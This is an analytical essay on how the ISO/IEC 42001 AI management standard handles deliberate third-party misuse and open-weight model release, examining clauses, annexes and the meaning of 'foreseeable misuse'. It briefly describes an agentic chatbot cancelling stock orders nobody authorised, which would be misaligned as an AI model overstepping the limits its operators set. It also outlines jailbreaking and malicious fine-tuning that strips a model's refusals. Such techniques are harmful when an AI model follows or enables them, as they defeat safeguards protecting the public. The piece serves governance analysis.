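# Deliberate misuse and open-weight release under ISO/IEC 42001

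## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cover, and what counts as third-party misuse?

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how an organisation manages artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Like ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, it is a management system standard, which means it applies to the organisation rather than to its products. It covers who is responsible for what, which policies managers have written down, how staff look for risks and respond to them, and how the organisation checks its own work. An organisation can follow the standard privately, or it can pay an independent certification body to audit it and issue a certificate.

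The same wording now applies in many countries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. The European standards body CEN approved the text on 13 March 2026, also unchanged, and the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) gave national standards bodies until September 2026 to adopt it. Certification remains voluntary. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with American and European rules.

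### What the certificate attests

ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), sets the rules for certification bodies. Under it, a certificate is an independent demonstration that a management system conforms to the requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. The organisation sets its own policy and objectives, but ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to write them down, monitor progress and commit to meeting applicable requirements, including the law. No clause fixes how safe a model must be or how well it must resist abuse, so an auditor can find full conformity in a company with modest aims. The auditor also looks at only a sample of the company's work, so no audit guarantees complete conformity, according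 to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*, published in July 2025, added further rules specific to AI. Under these rules, each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company may therefore announce that its AI management system is certified, but it may not put a certification mark on a model. That would require a separate product certification scheme, which could take the management certificate into account.

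According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which deals with AI in physical machinery such as robotaxis, also distinguishes auditing the organisation from evaluating the system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) is harsher, saying that the audit establishes only whether management processes exist. That is a little unfair, since the organisation must also monitor whether its controls work and correct them if they do not, although the organisation, not the standard, decides what counts as working.

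A company largely chooses how much of itself the certificate covers. Clause 4.3 requires an organisation to set and record the boundaries of its AI management system after considering its circumstances and the requirements of interested parties. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, guidance from an industry group, confirms that the certified "organisation" can be a single department. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that some certificates cover model development as well as products. But a company could also certify the team that runs its chat service and leave out the team that trains or publishes models. Anyone relying on a certificate therefore has to check its scope.

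### How the text works

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, which cover, in order, the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, as listed in ISO/IEC 17021-1. An organisation that doesn't meet a "shall" has a nonconformity and must deal with it, but ignoring a "should" is not by itself a nonconformity.

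Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine groups, ranging from AI policy to customer relationships. Nearly every control uses the word "shall", but under the annex's opening paragraph organisations need not use them all, so the "shall" binds only an organisation that has adopted that control. Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation, once it has decided which controls it needs, to check its list against Annex A to verify that it has left out nothing necessary. It can also design its own controls.

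Annex B gives guidance on carrying out each control, nearly all of it phrased with "should". An organisation must consider this guidance but may modify or replace it without having to justify the change, even though the annex is labelled "normative", a word that usually marks a binding part of a standard. Annex C is informative. It lists objectives an organisation might adopt, such as fairness, safety and security, and possible sources of risk, including complex environments, opaque systems, poor or poisoned training data, faulty hardware and immature technology. Annex D covers use in particular sectors and alongside other management standards. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an overview for privacy professionals, calls the standard "light on detail", which he thinks will suit companies already developing their own framework better than those hoping to find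 one ready-made.

Four terms recur throughout, and an invented company that sells a chatbot to pharmacies can illustrate them.

- **AI risk assessment** (clause 6.1.2) is the process by which the company identifies risks that bear on its AI objectives, analyses their consequences and likelihood, and ranks them. It ranks them against its own risk criteria, meaning its rules for telling an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one.
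- **AI system impact assessment** (clause 6.1.4) starts from the people affected. The company documents what the chatbot could do to individuals, groups and societies, for instance to patients who receive a wrong dose, and must then consider those findings in its risk assessment.
- **A control** is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, here perhaps a pharmacist's check on every dose the chatbot suggests. According to a note to the definition, a control may not always have the intended effect.
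- **The statement of applicability** is the document in which the company lists the controls it needs, with its reasons for including or excluding controls. A certificate must identify the version that the auditors relied on.

The duty to assess impact in Clause 6.1.4 is wider than Dhiman's summary, which says it arises where a system has high potential impact. The clause contains no such threshold. The guidance in Annex B does leave room for judgement, because a company's procedures should define the circumstances that call for an assessment, and these can include how critical the system's purpose is.

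### Models, systems and two ways of giving access

These duties apply to an "AI system", which is not quite the same as a general-purpose model. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from a companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), which defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It defines a model as a mathematical or other logical representation of something, such as a process or a body of data. In a language model, this representation is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts through training. The weights produce output only when software runs them. A chat service is a full AI system because it combines the model with an interface, user accounts, filters and standing instructions.

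A company that publishes only weights seems to have a weak case for claiming that it supplies no AI system and so has nothing to assess, though no clause explicitly rules the claim out. The company has to run the model to test it, and a running language model generates content. Clause 4.1 covers systems that an organisation develops or uses as well as those it provides. The model's lack of a single purpose does not help the company's case either, because the ISO/IEC vocabulary includes AI systems that address "a broad range of tasks". Under the deployment guidance in Annex B, an organisation should also consider whether it deploys components separately, with software and model as the example.

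The standard also distinguishes between organisations that develop AI (producers) and those that offer it as a product or service (providers). The developer of a general-purpose model usually does both, and "provider" is a convenient word for it in either role.

Such a provider can give outsiders access to its model in two ways. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the provider controls, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight release, the provider publishes the weights so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

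| | Hosted access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs? | The provider, which can record requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep logs at all |
| Who can withdraw access? | The provider, by closing an account or retiring the model | Nobody, once copies are in circulation; the provider can only stop offering the download |
| Who can alter the model? | The provider, and customers only so far as it sells further training as a service | Anyone with a copy, some skill and enough computing power |
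| Who controls the filters around the model? | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |

Arrangements in between are common. If a cloud company hosts a copy of another developer's open-weight model, the cloud company, not the original developer, holds the logs and can close accounts. A provider may also run its own chat service on a model whose weights are public. It can ban a user from the service, but the user can still download the model.

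### What counts as deliberate misuse

"Third party" has two meanings in this field. For auditors, it means the certification body, which is independent of the company it audits. In "third-party misuse", it means a downstream actor, which is anyone who uses, modifies or builds on a model after the provider has made it available.

Deliberate misuse is use by someone who means to cause harm or knows that the use is unlawful. Some standards documents call it abuse. If a pharmacist uses the pharmacy chatbot as instructed and it still suggests a wrong dose, that is an accident. A customer who skips the warning to consult a pharmacist and takes twice the dose he should has been careless. Someone who asks the chatbot for a fatal dose to poison a relative is deliberately misusing it. The difference is the user's purpose, which the provider often cannot see, because a frightened parent might type the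 same question.

Misbehaviour by the model itself is not third-party misuse. Suppose the company connects its chatbot to the stock system and the chatbot cancels orders that nobody told it to cancel. That is a serious problem for anyone managing AI, but no user meant any harm, and the fault lies in how the model behaves.

Three terms describe the cases that matter most for general-purpose models. *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block, without changing its weights. For example, a user jailbreaks a chatbot by coaxing it into writing a blackmail letter it had at first refused to write. People also jailbreak models for good reasons, especially to test them, so the act counts as deliberate misuse only when the purpose is harmful or the user knows it is unlawful.

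*Malicious fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's weights to remove its safeguards or add a harmful skill. A fraudster might download an open-weight model, train it until it no longer refuses to write scam messages, and pass the altered copy to others, who would not need to jailbreak it.

*Weapons uplift* is the extra ability a model gives someone who is trying to make or use a weapon, compared with what they could do without it. If a person with no scientific training gets further towards producing a nerve agent with a model than with a library and a search engine, the difference is the uplift. Uplift can result from jailbreaking or fine-tuning a model, but it can also occur without either if the model had no relevant safeguard.

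ISO/IEC 42001 defines none of these terms. The closest requirement is in the clause on impact assessment, which mentions "foreseeable misuse", and it is arguable whether that phrase covers a person who intends harm. This raises two questions for a certified provider. The first is whether it must assess deliberate misuse, so that omitting it would be a nonconformity. The second is whether it must act on what the assessment finds. The answers could differ, because an organisation that judges risks by its own criteria might document a danger carefully, call it acceptable and release the model unchanged.

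## What does the standard say about intended use and misuse?

The word "misuse" appears once in the binding clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, in clause 6.1.4. Two earlier requirements start from the intended purpose of an organisation's AI systems, but neither mentions people who might use the systems for other purposes.

### Clauses 4.1 and 6.1.1 start from purpose

Clause 4.1 deals with an organisation's circumstances. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it requires ("shall") an organisation to consider the intended purpose of the AI systems it develops, provides or uses, and to determine its own roles in relation to them. Neither requirement covers the purposes that other people might have for the same systems.

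One of the notes to the clause comes a little closer. It lists external issues an organisation can look at, including prohibited uses of AI, the competitive landscape, and the incentives or consequences associated with a system's intended purpose and use. A provider could take this as a prompt to ask who would gain from using its model for fraud, but it doesn't have to, because a note isn't binding. Under the drafting rules for all ISO and IEC standards (ISO/IEC, 2021), a note may not contain a requirement, a recommendation or even a permission.

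"Consider" is also a weak verb. According to ASQ's *ISO Clarification of Intent Table* (2022), in ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, "consider" means that an organisation must think about a topic but may then exclude it, while "take into account" means that it may not exclude it. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such definition, but it uses both expressions, and the difference could matter for clause 6.1.4.

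Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to determine its risks and opportunities according to the domain and application context of a system, its intended use, and the external and internal context from clause 4.1. The list does not mention misuse. A generous reader could still include it, since the application context of a public chatbot includes the people who will try to abuse it. The same clause also requires the organisation to determine which risks it needs to address to "prevent or reduce undesired effects", whoever causes them. A stricter reader would answer that the omission is deliberate, because clause 6.1.4 mentions misuse alongside intended use.

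The wording allows both readings. A team assessing the pharmacy chatbot under clause 6.1.1 alone would probably identify wrong doses and outdated drug data as risks. It could overlook the risk that someone uses the chatbot to plan a poisoning and still fairly claim to have met the clause.

### Clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4 bring in misuse

Under Clause 6.1.4, the AI system impact assessment "shall" determine the potential consequences of a system's "deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse" for individuals, groups and societies. Assessing foreseeable misuse is therefore mandatory, and a provider that assesses only the intended use has a nonconformity. Davies reads the clause the same way. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), written by a British certification body for its clients, recommends considering impacts for each intended use and each reasonably foreseeable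 misuse. There is a separate dispute over whether "foreseeable misuse" covers misuse by someone who means to cause harm.

The clause also requires the assessment to take into account the specific technical and societal context where the system is deployed and the jurisdictions that apply. The provider must document the result but doesn't have to publish it. It can share the result with interested parties "where appropriate", and it decides who those parties are.

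Finally, the provider must consider the results in its risk assessment, which brings misuse into that assessment even though clause 6.1.1 never names it. But the verb is again "consider". If the ISO 14001 reading applied here, a provider would have to think about its misuse findings but could then set them aside, while it could not set aside the context of deployment. That would be an odd result, and it rests on an analogy. Clause 6.1.2 weighs against that reading, because once a provider has identified a risk, it must assess the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. It then judges and treats the risk by its own criteria.

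The definition in clause 3.24 seems to go further. It describes an AI system impact assessment as a process in which an organisation identifies, evaluates and *addresses* impacts, whereas clause 6.1.4 uses only the verbs determine, document and consider. Under the drafting rules, a definition may not contain a requirement, so a provider that finds a route to misuse and does nothing about it has not breached clause 3.24. But the same rules make definitions authoritative on what a term means, so an auditor could fairly ask whether a process that never addresses impacts is an impact assessment at all.

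Clause 8.4 requires the provider to carry out these impact assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed to occur". The provider chooses the intervals and must retain the results. Clause 8.2, by contrast, requires a new risk assessment when significant changes are proposed *or occur*. The difference may be loose drafting, but it matters for open-weight models. A plan to publish the weights of a model that was previously available only as a hosted service is a proposed change, and almost certainly a significant one. Suppose that a month after the release a stranger posts a cheap method for removing the model's safeguards. Read literally, clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment if this change is significant, but clause 8.4 lets the impact assessment wait until its next scheduled date because nobody at the provider proposed the change.

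### Can a provider's role excuse it?

According to the first note to clause 4.1, an organisation's roles (provider, producer, customer, partner and so on) can determine whether, and how far, the requirements and controls apply. This appears to give organisations a way to avoid them.

The certification body Schellman tells clients in *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) that their role affects which requirements apply to them, as well as which controls. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral as AI producers, often upstream of the companies that sell products built on their models, and compares this arrangement to how cloud companies and their customers share responsibility. A developer that publishes weights and runs no service of its own might argue from this that it only produces the model, so whoever deploys the model should assess misuse.

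The argument is weak. Notes can't contain permissions, so this one can't permit anyone to skip a "shall", and ISO/IEC define a requirement as something from which an organisation claiming conformity may not deviate. Clause 6.1.4 also covers consequences of the "development, provision or use" of AI systems, which includes every role that a model developer could plausibly claim. The drafters probably added the remark because the note's list includes some roles for which much of the standard makes little sense, such as regulators and the people whom an AI system affects.

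There is also a practical objection to passing the duty to assess misuse down the chain with the model, because in the worst cases it would pass to the person planning the misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of the literature on managing the risks of the most capable general-purpose systems, points out that reusing a model, for instance by fine-tuning it, challenges the distinction between users and producers. Someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals is both a user and a producer.

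A provider's role can still affect how detailed its assessment is, because the guidance in B.5.2 says the process can vary with the organisation's role and field. A company that publishes weights can't describe every setting in which strangers will run them, so it would have to describe types of setting. The main recommendation in B.5.2 refers to an organisation that "provides and uses" AI systems and omits developers, but guidance can't narrow the clause it supports.

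A company can avoid the standard's requirements more effectively by leaving its model-release team outside the certified scope than by citing its role, because "organization" in the standard then means only the part of the company inside that scope.

### The guidance in Annex B

The remaining passages on misuse are in Annex B, which is labelled "normative" although its sentences use "should". The ISO/IEC drafting rules allow this because they define a normative element as one that sets out provisions, and they count recommendations as provisions alongside requirements. A normative annex can therefore consist entirely of recommendations. Annex B contains one "shall", in the restated control on data preparation, but it looks like a slip, since the annex restates every other control with "should".

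Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider this guidance for the controls it has determined to be necessary or relevant. Under B.1, the organisation does not have to justify leaving out any of the guidance, so a provider could adopt the control on societal impacts, list it in the statement of applicability, and omit the accompanying advice on misuse without explanation.

In practice the guidance probably has more force than this suggests. The University of Edinburgh's *Controls and Implementation*, a set of teaching slides, treats it as something to follow where possible, which is sensible but stricter than the text. Auditors should also know the guidance. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces the rule in ISO/IEC 42006 that an audit team must collectively know every Annex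 A control and its implementation. Such a team can ask a provider how it considered the advice on misuse, and the provider should be able to answer.

Under **B.5.2**, which gives guidance on the impact assessment process, an organisation should assess potential impacts "based on the intended purpose and use" of its systems. Its procedures should also cover who could be affected, given the system's intended purpose, use and characteristics. "Characteristics" is the most useful word here for anyone worried about misuse, because a model's ability to write a convincing scam email is one of its characteristics, whatever its maker intended. The annex's examples of circumstances that could call for an assessment don't include the potential for abuse, but the list is not exhaustive.

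Under the documentation guidance in **B.5.3**, the items an organisation "should consider documenting can include" the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is heavily hedged, even for a recommendation, but the hedging makes less difference than it seems to. Clause 6.1.4 already requires the provider to document the result of its assessment, which has to include the consequences of foreseeable misuse, and it would be hard to record those consequences without also recording the misuse.

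B.5.5, on societal impacts, has the plainest language about misuse in the standard. An organisation should consider how others can misuse its AI systems to create societal harms, and should analyse how "actors" can misuse them. The text refers to the use of AI to influence elections and to make deepfakes, which are synthetic images, audio or video of real people, and notes that these can lead to political and social unrest. Making a deepfake to influence an election is deliberate misuse. Another example is AI systems that prevent people from getting loans or insurance, where the misuse, if there is any, is more likely to be by a bank than a criminal. B.5.5 does not mention weapons, but it lists national security and health and safety among the areas where a system can affect society.

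These sentences appear in B.5.5 under the subheading "Other information", below the part headed "Implementation guidance". A provider could argue, weakly, that clause 6.1.3 obliges it to consider only the part headed as guidance. But the whole annex is titled "Implementation guidance for AI controls", and a sentence with "should" in it is a recommendation wherever it appears. Still, the standard's clearest passage on deliberate misuse is only advice, and a hurried reader may take it for background because of where it appears.

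B.8.2 is guidance on what to tell users. An organisation should document its criteria for deciding this, and the relevant criteria include the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. This works well for careless users. For example, if pharmacists tend to enter weights in pounds where the chatbot expects kilograms, the provider can warn them. But a warning won't stop someone who intends harm, and a detailed one might help them, so when the foreseeable misuse is deliberate, the same criterion could be a reason to publish less.

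Another recommendation, in B.6.2.6, applies once a system is running. If people use the system for purposes it was not designed for, or in ways the organisation did not anticipate, the organisation should consider whether those uses are appropriate. This gives the organisation a reason to review unexpected uses, including malicious ones, but only after they have begun.

### The missing malicious user

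The seven sources of risk in the informative Annex C all lie in the technology, its surroundings, or the way an organisation builds and runs it. They do not include people who deliberately use a properly working system to do harm. The word "misuse" appears in the annex under the heading of privacy, where it refers to misuse of personal data. The annex describes safety as the expectation that a system will not endanger people "under defined conditions", but a jailbreaker tries to get the model out of the conditions its developer had in mind.

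The absence of malicious use from Annex C doesn't exempt a provider from considering it. The annex is expressly not exhaustive, and its introduction recommends that organisations determine for themselves which risk sources are relevant. But people do use such lists as checklists, and a small team facing an audit could tick off all seven entries without recording malicious users as a risk.

Annex B does mention attackers, in its guidance on design documents and on monitoring. It names three threats: data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. In model stealing, an attacker copies a model without permission, for example by sending it many queries and training an imitation on the answers. In model inversion, an attacker works back from a model's outputs to the data used to train it, such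 as patients' records. All three are attacks on the system that harm its owner, its users or the people whose data went into it. They do not include misuse of a working model, such as using it to plan how to poison someone.

Jailbreaking defeats a safeguard, as an attack on the system would, but often in order to harm somebody outside it. The list of threats in B.6.2.6 is open-ended, so a provider can add jailbreaking to it, and a sensible provider would. But the standard's definition of information security gives providers little reason to do so, because it is based on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A chatbot that a user has coaxed into explaining how to make a nerve agent may have leaked none of the provider's secrets, damaged no data and stayed online throughout, so a security team working from the definition could truthfully report no security incident.

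Open-weight release widens the gap. There is little reason to steal a model that its owner gives away, and someone who retrains a downloaded copy to remove its refusals has not broken into any system. Almost all the harm that remains comes from people using the model rather than attacking it.

Other frameworks handle this differently. Ziosi and colleagues note that the generative AI profile from NIST, the American standards agency, treats human behaviour, including misuse, abuse and unsafe repurposing, as a critical source of risk. They also criticise leading AI companies' own safety frameworks for concentrating on what a model can do, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and covering the setting of use and the kind of access less systematically. The kind of access is a large part of the risk for an open-weight provider.

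### What is the intended use of a general-purpose model?

ISO/IEC 42001 never defines "intended use", so in practice the provider defines it. This is easy for many products. One of ISOQAR's sample scope statements covers a hosted platform for validating and reporting sales and marketing data, for use only by operations managers in the sales and marketing teams, which makes it clear what falls outside the scope. Defining intended use is harder for a general-purpose model, which can both draft a contract and explain organic chemistry, and whose developer may not know what most customers do with it.

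The same assumption affects how certification bodies choose auditors. Under ISO/IEC 42006, as NABCB reproduces it, a certification body defines the expertise an audit team needs partly by technical area. A technical area can be a field of AI such as natural language processing, an application such as fraud detection or healthcare, or a combination of the two. A large language model belongs to a field but has no particular application.

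Ziosi and colleagues attribute this to timing. They name ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that primarily address narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, and say that experts largely developed these standards before general-purpose systems emerged. Parts of the text support this. Annex B's examples of tasks for judging a system's performance are classification, regression, ranking, clustering and dimensionality reduction. These tasks sort, predict or compress data, and the list does not include writing text. The example of a performance measure is the F1 score, which summarises how well a system avoids false alarms and missed cases. But the deepfake passage shows that the drafters also considered generative systems. The standard therefore covers general-purpose models but suits them poorly. Others have tried to fill this gap. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose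 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, sets out practices for general-purpose models to complement broader guidance such as ISO/IEC 23894, the AI risk management standard to which ISO/IEC 42001 often refers.

The bad fit makes it harder to list misuses, because most methods for doing so begin with a clear idea of proper use. In a hazard and operability study, a technique that Ziosi and colleagues describe, a team goes through a system's parameters and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to find departures from the design intent. "More pressure" is a meaningful departure for a chemical plant, but it is much less obvious what counts as a departure for a model designed to answer whatever people ask.

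A provider could identify risks without first settling the system's intended use. Ziosi and colleagues mention one proposal that starts from a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, and another that works backwards from a possible harm to its causes. Under the first, a provider could begin with "this model can find flaws in software", and under the second, with "someone has emptied a hospital's bank account".

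According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They say methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, since what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other systems they build it into. Their paper is a literature review and gives no count of organisations, so the claim about most organisations is better treated as the informed judgement of a large group of specialists than as a measurement. They see broad agreement that risk managers should look beyond intended use, and they class the problem as one of implementation, which includes giving companies a reason to do so.

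The provider has to document the model's intended use, and the wording has consequences. For example, one company might describe its model as a "business assistant" while another offers the same model for "any lawful task".

| Someone asks the model to … | "Business assistant" | "Any lawful task" |
|---|---|---|
| draft a contract with a supplier | Intended | Intended |
| explain to a student how nerve agents affect the body | Not intended, though harmless | Intended |
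| write thousands of political posts under invented names | Not intended | Intended wherever the law allows it |
| write software to rob a bank | Not intended | Not intended |

The narrow description makes the early steps lighter. The company has fewer intended uses to examine under clause 6.1.1, and testing can shrink too, because the guidance in B.6.2.4 suggests choosing test data that represent the intended domain of use. But nearly every worrying use becomes unintended, so the category of foreseeable misuse grows. A company that releases a general-purpose model to the public can hardly claim that it didn't expect people to use it outside the office.

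A provider that states a narrow intended use must still consider the application context, which clause 6.1.1 lists separately. An auditor can also compare the stated use with the company's advertising. If the provider has adopted control A.9.4, it has committed to keeping use within the intended uses, which is harder the more narrowly it defines them.

The broad description brings the nerve-agent lesson and the political posts inside the intended use. The provider must then assess their consequences as part of ordinary operation, without anyone having to decide whether they count as misuse. But if every legal use is intended, the provider cannot go through "each intended use", as ISOQAR recommends. It will have to assess groups of uses, and may define them so broadly that it learns little from the assessment. What is lawful also varies between jurisdictions. Clause 6.1.4 requires the assessment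 to take account of the applicable jurisdictions, which could mean most of the world for weights that anyone can download.

The broad wording has one advantage for safety, because dangerous knowledge is often the same whoever asks for it. A company that treats chemistry lessons as an intended use has to examine what its model teaches about nerve agents, which is the same explanation a poisoner would get. A company that describes its model as a "business assistant" would examine that explanation only when assessing misuse. The wording makes no difference for the bank robber's software, which falls outside both descriptions. Only the phrase "foreseeable misuse" could require either company to assess it.

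## Does "foreseeable misuse" include deliberate harm?

ISO/IEC 42001 does not define "foreseeable misuse". Clause 3 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition contains 26 definitions, but none for "misuse" or "intended use". For other terms, it refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary.

The vocabulary is unlikely to help. Its British edition, BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), groups the definitions under seven headings: AI, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, natural language processing and computer vision. None of these concerns how people use a system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), the final draft of a later standard, ISO/IEC 42005, also provides some indirect evidence. It uses the same vocabulary but adds its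 own definitions of "intended use" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which would hardly have been necessary if the vocabulary already had them.

A provider therefore has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words or borrow a definition from another field. In ordinary English, burglary is a foreseeable misuse of a crowbar. But safety engineers have a technical term with almost the same wording, and some of their definitions of it would exclude burglary.

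### The case for leaving deliberate harm out

The technical term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which is guidance for standards committees on how to deal with safety. It defines intended use as "use in accordance with information provided with a product or system". If there is no such information, the intended use is whatever people generally understand the product to be for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A note adds that this includes the behaviour of all types of users, such as elderly people, children and people with disabilities.

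Guide 51 requires drafters to consider unintended uses that are predictable from the collective experience of a product's users, and recommends particular attention to vulnerable consumers, who often can't recognise the hazard. These are people who might misunderstand a product or struggle with it, not people who want to hurt someone. ISO's committee on consumer policy and IEC's advisory committee on safety prepared the guide together, which may explain the emphasis. Machinery law has a similar idea, where the term describes the use a manufacturer should expect, according to *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short statement from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety in standards.

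Guide 51 is silent about criminals, but a later European paper is not. A working group of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it because committees were interpreting these terms differently, and the technical boards of both bodies approved it in August 2021. CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021) divides misuse into two kinds:

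- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** results from "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". The user acts in good faith. He may ignore the instructions on purpose, but he does not intend to do anything unlawful.
- **Abuse** is use that the manufacturer could not reasonably have anticipated, *or* use that the user fully knows to be unlawful. Manufacturers and the writers of standards need not take it into consideration, except in some areas, of which the paper's example is security.

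Because of the "or" in the definition of abuse, a crime counts as abuse even if the manufacturer foresaw it. A crowbar maker may know that burglars buy crowbars and still leave burglary out of its risk analysis, because burglars knowingly break the law.

Another precedent is IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, which has a category called "abnormal use". The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes the definition as a conscious act or omission that violates normal use and that the manufacturer could not reasonably control any further through the design of the user interface. The standard's examples are sabotage, gross negligence and deliberate disregard of safety information. All abnormal use is outside its scope, so the standard requires the manufacturer of an infusion pump to design a dial that a tired nurse won't misread, but not to prevent someone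 from deliberately using the pump to kill a patient.

There are practical reasons to exclude deliberate harm. Manufacturers can learn how ordinary people misuse a product from accident reports and experience with similar products, the sources CEN and CENELEC recommend. Criminals are harder to study, and they change their methods when somebody blocks them. If "foreseeable misuse" covered every crime someone could imagine committing with a language model, no impact assessment would be complete, and an auditor could find a nonconformity in any company.

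Finally, a committee that uses an established phrase without defining it presumably intends its established meaning. ISO/IEC 42001 even mentions Guide 51, in a note to clause 6.1.1, as a source for a definition of risk that an organisation might adopt.

### The case for including it

The broad reading is based on the word "misuse". Even CEN and CENELEC understand misuse to include abuse, and restrict the meaning of only the longer term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Clause 6.1.4 instead requires an assessment of "foreseeable misuse", which by their definitions would mean any misuse, including abuse, that the provider can foresee.

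The missing "reasonably" does not deserve much weight, however. The guidance in B.5.3 on documenting the same assessment refers to "reasonable foreseeable misuse", and the grammatical slip suggests that the drafters did not choose these words with great care. The adverb would not settle the question anyway, because it limits how much foresight anyone can expect of the provider, not the motives of the people whose behaviour the provider has to foresee. A bank, for example, can reasonably foresee that people will try to rob it.

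Annex B is better evidence that "misuse" includes deliberate harm. The paragraph in B.5.5 that contains the examples of election influence and deepfakes also recommends analysing how "actors" can misuse AI systems. "Actors" would be a strange word for customers who misuse a system out of confusion. If "misuse" in clause 6.1.4 excluded people acting in bad faith, the word would have a different meaning in the requirement than in the guidance on implementing it. Guidance can't create a requirement, but it can show what the drafters meant by a word they left undefined.

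Guide 51 also fits the impact assessment badly because it defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A deepfake that swings an election may cause none of these. Clause 6.1.4 requires the provider to assess consequences for societies, and Annex B's examples of societal impact include misinformation, access to financial services and the workings of government. A provider that adopted all of Guide 51's concepts would miss many of these impacts. The note that mentions the guide offers only its definition of risk, as one option among others, and does not concern misuse.

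Medical-device practice supports the narrow reading less than the term "abnormal use" suggests. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse almost word for word as Guide 51 does. But it adds a note that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional", which the Serbian standards institute (ISS) reproduces in *reasonably foreseeable misuse*.

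According to the Johner Institute, foreseeable abnormal use falls within the risk management standard, ISO 14971, even though it is outside the usability standard, IEC 62366-1. The usability standard assumes a "good user" who forgets things and makes mistakes, while ISO 14971 also covers a "bad user". On this account, IEC 62366-1 excludes sabotage because better usability can't prevent it. A risk manager who could foresee sabotage would still have to consider it, since other measures, such as a locked cabinet, might prevent it.

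The institute also says manufacturers should treat anything that has happened once as reasonably foreseeable. By that test, jailbreaking became foreseeable the first time somebody did it. The institute warns manufacturers not to assume that something was unforeseeable just because they failed to anticipate it.

A provider could argue that the exception for security, where abuse matters, should extend to AI, or at least to the parts of AI that resemble security. ISO/IEC 42001 lists security among the concerns that an organisation's processes should manage, and a note to clause 6.1.4 mentions security impact assessments as a type that an organisation can require. The standard's definition of information security fits jailbreaking poorly, but the reason for the exception still applies, because security work and a model's refusals both make sense only if there is an adversary. A provider that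 tested refusals only on well-meaning users would not learn whether they work against people who try to get around them.

### ISO/IEC 42005 and the EU AI Act

The obvious place to settle the question was the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (May 2025). It has an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001. It also has separate headings for unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a company that follows it will write something about misuse. But because it is only guidance, a company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it.

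The definitions in the final draft leave the dispute open and complicate it. The draft adapts Guide 51's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse to AI systems, but replaces readily predictable "human behaviour" with readily predictable behaviour "of intended users". Intended users are the groups of people or the information systems that the AI system is designed for. The change may be accidental, since the source line under the definition records two other changes to Guide 51's wording but not this one, and the first note still refers to all types of users.

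Taken literally, the change matters for a specialist product. If the pharmacy chatbot is for pharmacists only, a thief who steals a pharmacist's login is not an intended user, so his behaviour would fall outside the definition however predictable it was. The change makes little difference for a public chatbot or a model that anyone can download, because the intended users are almost everybody, including criminals. A provider could not avoid this by declaring that its weights are for researchers and developers, because someone who retrains a model to write scams is also a developer.

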